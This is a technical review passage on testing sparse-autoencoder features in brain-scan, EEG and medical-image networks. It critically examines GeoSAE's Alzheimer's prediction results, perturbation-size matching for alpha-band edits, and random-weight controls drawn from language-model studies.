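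Some evidence suggests that units that recur across networks are easier to interpret. Zhou and Klindt scored how selectively each unit responded and how closely the best-matching unit in another network tracked its responses. The two scores were positively related in all 12 comparisons between image networks, and more weakly related in language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

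Still, agreement can have causes unrelated to meaning. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same frozen early layers, the later units matched much better, even with only two shared blocks. Brain-scan networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network also share a starting point, so their agreement is weak evidence that their features mean anything. Separate runs can also learn the same scanner difference. Repeated runs of ICA on the four-position study would return the same mixtures of tissue loss and age.

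A stricter test would start each network from different random weights and train it on different people from different sites. The analyst would then match units across the networks using the same new scans, and compare the result with matches between untrained networks and between randomly rotated versions of the trained ones. A feature that recurred in this test would be unlikely to come from one set of starting weights or one scanner. It could still be a mixture of tissue loss and age, and separating them would require scans in which one varies while the other stays the same.

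## How can individual features be tested on brain scans and recordings?

A network's individual units may not represent anything meaningful, so researchers often look for directions in its representations that do. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then have to label the features. They can't do this for brain scans by looking at the inputs, so they compare the features with clinical records or edit the inputs and measure what changes, though either method can make a label seem convincing for the wrong reason.

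### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder represents each of a neural network's activations with a few signals from a large set, an idea that comes from neuroscience. According to Barez and colleagues, early studies proposed that the brain represents information this way. In the 1990s, researchers broke natural images down in the same way and got signals that resembled the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex.

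Its encoder turns a representation *h* into one number per feature, called a pre-activation:

*a* = *W*(*h* − *c*) + *b*

The TopK step then keeps only the largest few:

*z*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ if *a*ⱼ is positive and among the *k* largest, and 0 otherwise

Finally, the decoder rebuilds the representation from the features that are still active:

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Each column of *D* is one feature's direction in the space of representations, and *z*ⱼ is the amount of that feature in the scan. Training adjusts *W*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make the squared error |*h* − *ĥ*|² small. The dictionary usually has more features than the representation has dimensions. The encoder calculates *z* in one pass. Older methods searched for the best *z* separately for every *h*, which is too slow for large networks.

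The four scans from the rotation example show how sparsity can pick out axes. They lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), where the first number is tissue loss and the second is age. With four features and *k* = 1, a dictionary whose directions point at the four scans reconstructs all of them perfectly. Its features stand for above-average tissue loss, below-average tissue loss, above-average age and below-average age. A dictionary with the mixed directions, halfway between the scans, reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.5, 0.5) at best, with a squared error of 0.5. Training would therefore favour the unmixed features, even though ICA would return the mixed ones. Training would also find the same features if somebody had rotated the representations first.

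The answer depends on the settings, though. With *k* = 2, the mixed dictionary is also perfect, because it can add two of its features to get (1, 0). If many older people in the study had lost tissue, their scans would lie near (1, 1), and with *k* = 1 and room for a fifth feature, training would probably add one for the combination. A researcher might again label that feature "brain ageing".

### Naming a feature without reading the input

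Researchers can name a feature in a language model by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or by asking another language model to describe them. For features learned from recordings of brain activity, the names have to come from another source.

Individual features can be tested in animal experiments, where the researcher controls what the animal sees. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that predicts what mice are looking at from recordings of cells in their visual cortex. The mice watched stripes drifting in eight directions at five rates, for 40 combinations. The median feature of a sparse autoencoder responded to 40% of the combinations, compared with 90% for the network's own units. When the team set the features associated with one property to zero, the network became worse at processing that property. This is better evidence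 than a correlation, because it shows that the network's output depends on those features. But the team determined each feature's preferences from the network's predictions of the stripes instead of the stripes the mice saw, and those predictions were right only about 45% of the time.

Researchers can't induce a disease such as Alzheimer's in controlled amounts, so for most conditions they have to use patient records to name features. *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, 2026) links the features of three EEG networks to clinical information. *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) sorts features of sleep recordings into five groups of concepts, including sleep stage, demographics and disease. It counts a feature as having a single meaning if everything the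 feature tracks belongs to one group. This standard is loose because a feature that mixes age with body mass index would pass, since both are demographics. The study also scores the representations without a sparse autoencoder, which is the right baseline for testing whether the autoencoder's features improve on the original axes.

### GeoSAE: features of brain scans with age removed

Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (*GeoSAE*, 2026) applied the method to structural brain scans. They ran 13,218 scans of 1,974 people from ADNI and 1,266 scans of 690 people from AIBL, an Australian study of ageing, through BrainIAC with its weights frozen. For each of the network's 12 layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct each scan's 768 summary numbers using 1,536 features, with *k* = 16.

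The ordinary method nearly failed. At the ninth layer, only 23 of the 1,536 features were ever active. TopK is partly responsible, because a feature outside the top 16 has no effect on the reconstruction, so training does not adjust it and it may never become active. Nerrise and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on a neighbour graph:

*λ* Σ *w*ᵢⱼ|*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ|², where *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(−|*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ|² / 2*σ*²)

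The sum runs over pairs of scans in which at least one is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and *σ* is the median distance between neighbours. The penalty makes the pre-activations of neighbouring scans more similar. Because it applies before the TopK step, it also adjusts inactive features. The model with *λ* = 0.1 had 161 features that were active at least once.

The penalty doesn't directly reward a feature for becoming active. On its own, it would be smallest if every scan had identical pre-activations, which may be why raising *λ* to 10 left only 14 active features. A scan's neighbours are probably often other scans of the same person, because ADNI has nearly seven scans per participant here, so much of the penalty's effect may be to keep a person's features stable from visit to visit. The penalty also builds the distances between scans into the features, so if the features agreed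 with a map of the same representations, that would not be independent evidence for either.

To name the features, the team measured how closely each one followed diagnosis, sex, APOE4 (a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease) and five other health conditions. Age is related to nearly all of these, so they used partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that both sides share with age. If *r*ⱼc is the correlation between feature *j* and clinical property *c*, and *r*ⱼₐ and *r*cₐ are their correlations with age, the partial correlation is

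(*r*ⱼc − *r*ⱼₐ*r*cₐ) / (√(1 − *r*ⱼₐ²) √(1 − *r*cₐ²))

Suppose a feature correlates at 0.30 with diagnosis and 0.60 with age, and diagnosis correlates at 0.40 with age. The partial correlation between the feature and diagnosis, controlling for age, is (0.30 − 0.24) / (0.80 × 0.92), or about 0.08, so most of the apparent link to the disease came from age. The team used rank correlations and corrected for the large number of tests. They then labeled each feature with the property that had the strongest significant partial correlation.

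The correction was necessary because, without it, every feature followed age more closely than diagnosis. If age had been one of the possible labels, no feature would have counted as related to Alzheimer's disease. But the formula removes only the part of the relationship with age that is linear in the ranks, and it does not remove other effects, such as those of the scanner.

A label can also rest on a very weak relationship. With 13,218 independent scans, a correlation of about 0.02 would reach a p-value of 0.05 before correction for multiple tests, though repeat scans of one person are not independent. Even so, 122 of the 161 features had no specific label. The team concentrated on the 16 features that were active most often, all of which had labels: five related to Alzheimer's disease, six to sex and five to APOE4.

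### How much the sixteen features add

The main test was predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. Of 926 such people in ADNI, 343 did and 583 remained stable. The team gave different summaries of each person's scan to a logistic regression and scored its predictions for people not included in its training. One comparison used a β-VAE, an autoencoder with a penalty that pushes its hidden numbers to vary independently.

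| Input | Numbers per person | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and APOE4 | 3 | 0.643 |
| Full BrainIAC representation | 768 | 0.687 |
| PCA | 16 | 0.734 |
| Ordinary TopK autoencoder | 16 | 0.737 |
| β-VAE | 16 | 0.740 |
| GeoSAE, most active features | 16 | 0.746 |
| GeoSAE, random active features | 16 | 0.574 |

Sixteen features did better than all 768 numbers, but this probably has little to do with what the features mean. Each regression trained on about 741 people, so the one using all 768 numbers had more inputs than people and could easily overfit. Reducing the number of inputs with PCA removes that problem just as well. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper's introduction reports an AUC of 0.732 for the full representation instead of 0.687.

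GeoSAE's AUC is only 0.012 higher than PCA's. For groups of 343 and 583 people, an AUC near 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.017 from the choice of people alone. Two methods tested on the same people share much of that error. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.011, so GeoSAE's lead would be roughly one standard error. Confirming a lead of that size would take about 3,000 people. Nerrise and colleagues report much smaller errors, 0.002 for GeoSAE and 0.004 for PCA. These probably reflect how the score varies when the same people are divided differently.

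Small changes to GeoSAE's settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Allowing 32 active features instead of 16 lowered the AUC to 0.729, and doubling the dictionary lowered it to 0.734, the same as PCA. The ninth layer was also where prediction peaked. Tuning a method on the same people used to score it tends to make it look slightly better than it is. GeoSAE's features probably predict about as well as PCA's. They would still be useful if they were easier to name, but the AUC doesn't measure that.

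The low score for random features doesn't show that BrainIAC's training produced the chosen features. Nerrise and colleagues drew the random features from the 161 active ones in the same dictionary, which was trained on the same BrainIAC representations. Many of the 161 are probably active in only a few scans, so a random set would be zero for most people. The comparison therefore supports choosing features that are often active. The team did not repeat the procedure on a BrainIAC with random weights. Untrained networks can preserve a good deal of information about age and anatomy, so some of the features might appear there as well.

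A more direct test of the labels used each group of features by itself. The seven features labelled as related to Alzheimer's disease gave an AUC of 0.720, while the 13 labelled with other health conditions gave 0.507, about the same as guessing. This is the best evidence that the labels carry some information. Removing the Alzheimer's features lowered the AUC by only 0.017, although Nerrise and colleagues call them necessary. Features with other labels, or none, must therefore contain much of the same information.

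Two design choices may make the prediction look better than it is. The team used each person's latest scan, so unless they excluded scans made after a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, part of the task was to recognise the disease rather than predict it. They also trained the dictionary on 90% of ADNI's participants, which must include most of the people in the prediction test. *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, the documentation for a dictionary of BrainLM features, describes a stricter approach. Its developers set aside 280 of 936 people before any interpretation began and trained the dictionary on the other 656. The ADNI dictionary was trained without diagnoses, so the overlap may have only a small effect on the AUC, but checking this would require a test on people who were not in the dictionary's training data.

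### A second cohort, scanner makers and brain regions

To test the features on unseen people, Nerrise and colleagues applied the ADNI dictionary to AIBL scans without retraining and recalculated all the correlations. Across features, the age-adjusted correlations with diagnosis agreed closely between the two cohorts, with a correlation of 0.89. Seven features had an Alzheimer's label in one cohort and six in the other. The team could not repeat the prediction test because only 11 people in AIBL went from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease.

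The paper gives more prominence to the correlation between how strongly the 16 features were active in the two cohorts, which was 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary sparse autoencoder. This is an improvement in stability, but a stable feature isn't necessarily meaningful. A feature for head size, or for a common type of scanner, could also be about equally active in two large cohorts. The agreement about diagnosis is better evidence of meaning because it concerns what the features are associated with.

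Between 11 and 29 features per layer were associated with the scanner's manufacturer, mostly in the last three layers, where prediction also got worse. The labelling procedure could not have revealed this, because manufacturer was not among the possible labels. The team tested it afterwards as one of 31 secondary properties. A feature labelled with Alzheimer's disease could therefore also vary with the manufacturer, especially if some sites recruited more patients than others. Adjusting for manufacturer and site as well as age would be a simple improvement.

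The same secondary tests linked 26 of the 161 features to memantine and 17 to donepezil, both drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Nerrise and colleagues connect this with known effects of such drugs on the brain. A simpler explanation is that doctors prescribe these drugs to people who already have the disease, so any feature associated with the disease will also be associated with the prescriptions.

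The team also checked which brain regions were linked to the four features that best predicted Alzheimer's disease. For each feature, they took the 50 scans with the highest activation and traced which parts were weighted most by BrainIAC's attention, the step that combines information from different blocks of a scan. For two features, these parts were in and around the hippocampus, where the disease usually starts. For another, they were in deep structures and the fluid-filled ventricles, and for the last, in a more scattered set of regions that the disease reaches later.

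These locations are plausible, but almost any location would have been, since the disease eventually affects most of the brain. The attention weights also come from BrainIAC, and the sparse autoencoder is used only to choose the 50 scans, so any other feature that was highest in the same scans would produce the same picture. Comparing this picture with one for 50 random patients of the same age would show how much of it is specific to the feature.

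### Editing the recording instead

Correlations with records can't show what in the input makes a feature active. Removing one part of the input and seeing the feature change is stronger evidence, but a large edit may change many features simply because it is large. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, measured how much the size of an edit matters for EEG.

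EEG is well suited to testing features because a researcher can filter out a band of frequencies and calculate exactly how much the signal changed. The team removed the alpha band, from 8 to 12 cycles per second, and compared the effect with that of removing a control band of equal width, from 30 to 34. They used three networks. CBraMod and REVE are EEG networks, while DINOv3 was trained on photographs and received each recording as an image. Three data sets and three depths in each network gave 27 combinations, each with its own TopK autoencoder.

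For each feature, they calculated how often it was active, *f*, before and after an edit. The result for each combination is a ratio:

*R* = average |*f*(alpha removed) − *f*(unedited)| / average |*f*(control removed) − *f*(unedited)|

The averages cover all features. They use absolute values because TopK fixes the number of active features, so every increase comes with a decrease elsewhere and the plain average would be zero.

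In all 27 combinations, removing the alpha band changed the features more than removing the control band did, on average 7.33 times as much. But removing the alpha band also changed the recording itself far more, because EEG signals are much stronger at low frequencies. Measured by ordinary distance between the signals before and after, this change was 3.4 to 8.3 times as large as the control change, depending on the data set. The larger effect on the features therefore does not by itself show that the networks had learned about alpha waves.

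Cao and colleagues therefore made the two edits equal in size for every recording. They measured an edit's size by *D*, the squared distance between the original and edited signals divided by the squared size of the original. They kept the smaller edit at full strength and mixed the larger one with the original signal, giving the edited signal a weight of

√(smaller *D* / larger *D*)

If removing alpha gives *D* = 0.64 and removing the control band gives 0.01, the weight is √(0.01/0.64), or 0.125. The new signal is then one-eighth the edited signal plus seven-eighths the original. The actual weights for alpha were typically 0.12, 0.15 and 0.36 in the three data sets.

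With edits of equal size, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and 19 of the 27 combinations stayed above 1.

| Network | Average ratio after matching | Combinations above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| REVE | 1.81 | 9 of 9 |
| CBraMod | 1.41 | 7 of 9 |
| DINOv3 | 1.02 | 3 of 9 |

Most of the apparent preference for alpha was therefore due to size. A modest preference remained in the two EEG networks, while the network trained on photographs showed almost none on average. Training on EEG could explain that pattern, but the networks also differ in other ways, and the team did not test untrained copies. The test sets contained only 2, 4 and 15 people, so the averages may not hold for a wider population.

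The result also depends on how the size of an edit is measured. Instead of matching the edits, the team tried dividing the original results by the size of each edit. Dividing by distance gave a ratio of 1.32, but dividing by the energy removed gave 0.28, with the control band ahead in every combination. The ratios probably differ because the energy removed was roughly the square of the distance. Dividing by energy is fair only if the features' response grows with the square of the edit's size. If the response grows more slowly, dividing by energy overcorrects for the larger edit. Matching the edits beforehand avoids having to guess how the response grows.

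### From sensitivity to meaning

Cao and colleagues rank such findings by how strong a claim they support. The two middle claims are easy to confuse because both require edits of equal size.

| Evidence | Claim | Status in the EEG study |
|---|---|---|
| Features change when alpha is removed | Sensitivity | Shown in all 27 combinations |
| They change more than for one other edit of equal size | Relative sensitivity | Shown in 19 of 27 |
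| They change more than for a range of other edits of equal size | Specificity | Not tested |
| One feature stands for alpha waves | Meaning | Not shown |

A single control band isn't enough to show that the features are specific to the band being tested, because they might respond just as strongly to the removal of another band, such as 4 to 8 cycles per second. An average over the whole dictionary also can't justify the name given to one feature. TopK makes this harder because when an edit slightly weakens one feature, the feature just below the cut-off can take its place. Both then change, even though the second is unrelated to what the researcher removed.

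The team also checked whether features that reacted to alpha removal correlated with the amount of alpha in unedited recordings. Simple alpha detectors should show a strongly positive correlation. The average was −0.07, and the correlation was negative in 23 of the 27 combinations. The average absolute correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for equally active features that did not react selectively to alpha. So these features are somehow related to alpha, but a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variance. The relationship could be more complicated. For example, a feature might respond to short bursts of alpha in one part of the head, which a correlation with total alpha would largely miss.

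GeoSAE's labels are associations found in scans, adjusted for one alternative explanation and consistent across two cohorts. The study did not edit any scans, so it does not show what in a scan activates a feature.

### Do random networks give equally good features?

Untrained controls matter as much for single features as for whole representations, and the most surprising results come from language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In some copies, the random weights had the same average and spread as the trained ones.

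A larger language model then described each feature from the passages that activated it. Using only this description, a language model had to identify which of the marked words had activated the feature. Scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. Scores were near chance for a control in which a word got a new random code every time it appeared. The features of the random networks therefore follow some pattern that a description can capture.

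In the random networks, features at every depth tended to be active for one word or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers covered a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. The description scores did not reflect this difference, because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe accurately, for example as "active on the word *Tuesday*."

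Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve sparse structure already in the text. If an input is a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, a random layer that multiplies it by *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The directions change, but the same few features are active, and a sparse autoencoder can still find them. With brain scans, random layers could similarly preserve a feature for a scanner or for large ventricles.

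Other tests of language models do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a network's own dimensions, without a sparse autoencoder. In random copies of two models, none of 175 candidate features reached the required score, and in a third model 11 did. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for the random copies and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models. Comparing trained networks with random ones can therefore be informative, as long as the score measures more than whether a feature is easy to describe.

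### Does the dictionary itself need training?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. One baseline froze the decoder's feature directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder at its random starting values. A third let the decoder's feature directions move, but only up to about 37 degrees from where they started (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

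| Measure | Fully trained | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores can't show that a dictionary is meaningful. The claim is strongest for the probes, which used only the single best feature for each concept. Gemma's dictionary has 73,728 features, so a few will match almost any concept by luck. The claim is weaker for the other scores, because the results closest to the trained version's came from the baseline whose directions could still move, and a turn of 37 degrees leaves considerable room for learning. With fully random directions, the share of variance reconstructed fell to 0.58, and editing success was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to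 0.74 for the trained version.

The team also made artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, built from about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, four kinds of sparse autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which GeoSAE builds on, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

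This is mildly encouraging for GeoSAE. Its dictionary reconstructs more than 99% of the variance, though in the artificial data a good reconstruction did not guarantee that a dictionary had found the right features. The bias towards common features is a greater concern for medicine, because such a dictionary is most likely to miss rare features, such as those of a rare disease. Choosing the 16 most active features makes this even more likely.

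### The nearest test on medical scans

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on representations of 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans of many body parts. The representations came from BiomedParse (trained on medical images), DINOv3, and a version of BiomedParse with random weights, which provided the missing control for ordinary medical images.

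They scored how well each dictionary identified anatomy and whether each of its features had a single meaning. For each feature, they took the ten slices that activated it most and multiplied a measure of how similar the slices' sets of visible organs were by a measure of how few different organs appeared overall. The table gives ranges across 32 settings for each network, except for the trained networks' anatomy figures, which come from their full representations.

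| Network | Variance reconstructed | AUC for anatomy | Single-meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.89–0.94 | 0.907 | 0.036–0.394 |
| DINOv3 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.912 | 0.356–0.714 |
| Untrained BiomedParse | 0.59–0.92 | 0.606–0.651 | 0.038–0.202 |

The best sparse dictionaries kept over 90% of the trained networks' AUC and still did far better than the untrained network, so training clearly mattered for recognising anatomy. Reconstruction quality didn't show this, because a dictionary can rebuild a random network's representations almost as well. DINOv3's features also scored well above the untrained network's on the single-meaning score. Wesp and colleagues say the same of BiomedParse, but its range overlaps with the untrained network's, so for some settings its features were no more coherent than a random network's.

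Organs are easier to recognize than disease because a person can see a liver on a slice. The collection contained no pathological cases, and the team used single slices. Their result therefore shows that the control can detect a benefit from training, but it does not show that BrainIAC would pass the control for Alzheimer's disease.

A matching test on brain scans would apply the GeoSAE procedure to the trained BrainIAC, to several copies of it with random weights, and to a plain list of brain region volumes as the raw-input control. It would also include a dictionary with random directions on the trained BrainIAC. Every version should have the same dictionary size and the same number of active features. The researchers would train the dictionaries on one group of people and name the features in a second. In a third group, from different sites, they would count how many features kept their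 names after adjustment for age, sex, site and scanner. If the random copies yielded as many stable Alzheimer's features as the trained network, the names would describe the scans rather than anything BrainIAC had learned.

Researchers could then test the features that passed on edited scans. For a feature named after shrinkage of the hippocampus, a program could shrink only the hippocampus in healthy people's scans. The controls would be changes to the cortex, the ventricles, overall brightness and head position, each scaled to produce the same squared difference in voxel intensities. The network's own units should be tested on the same edits, to check whether the dictionary's features are more selective. A feature that responded much more to the hippocampus edit than to every control would meet the standard for specificity, as long as the network still processed the edited scans as it does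 scans of real brains. To test whether predictions of Alzheimer's disease depend on that feature, researchers could set it to zero and measure whether the predictions get worse, as Freeman and colleagues did for moving stripes.
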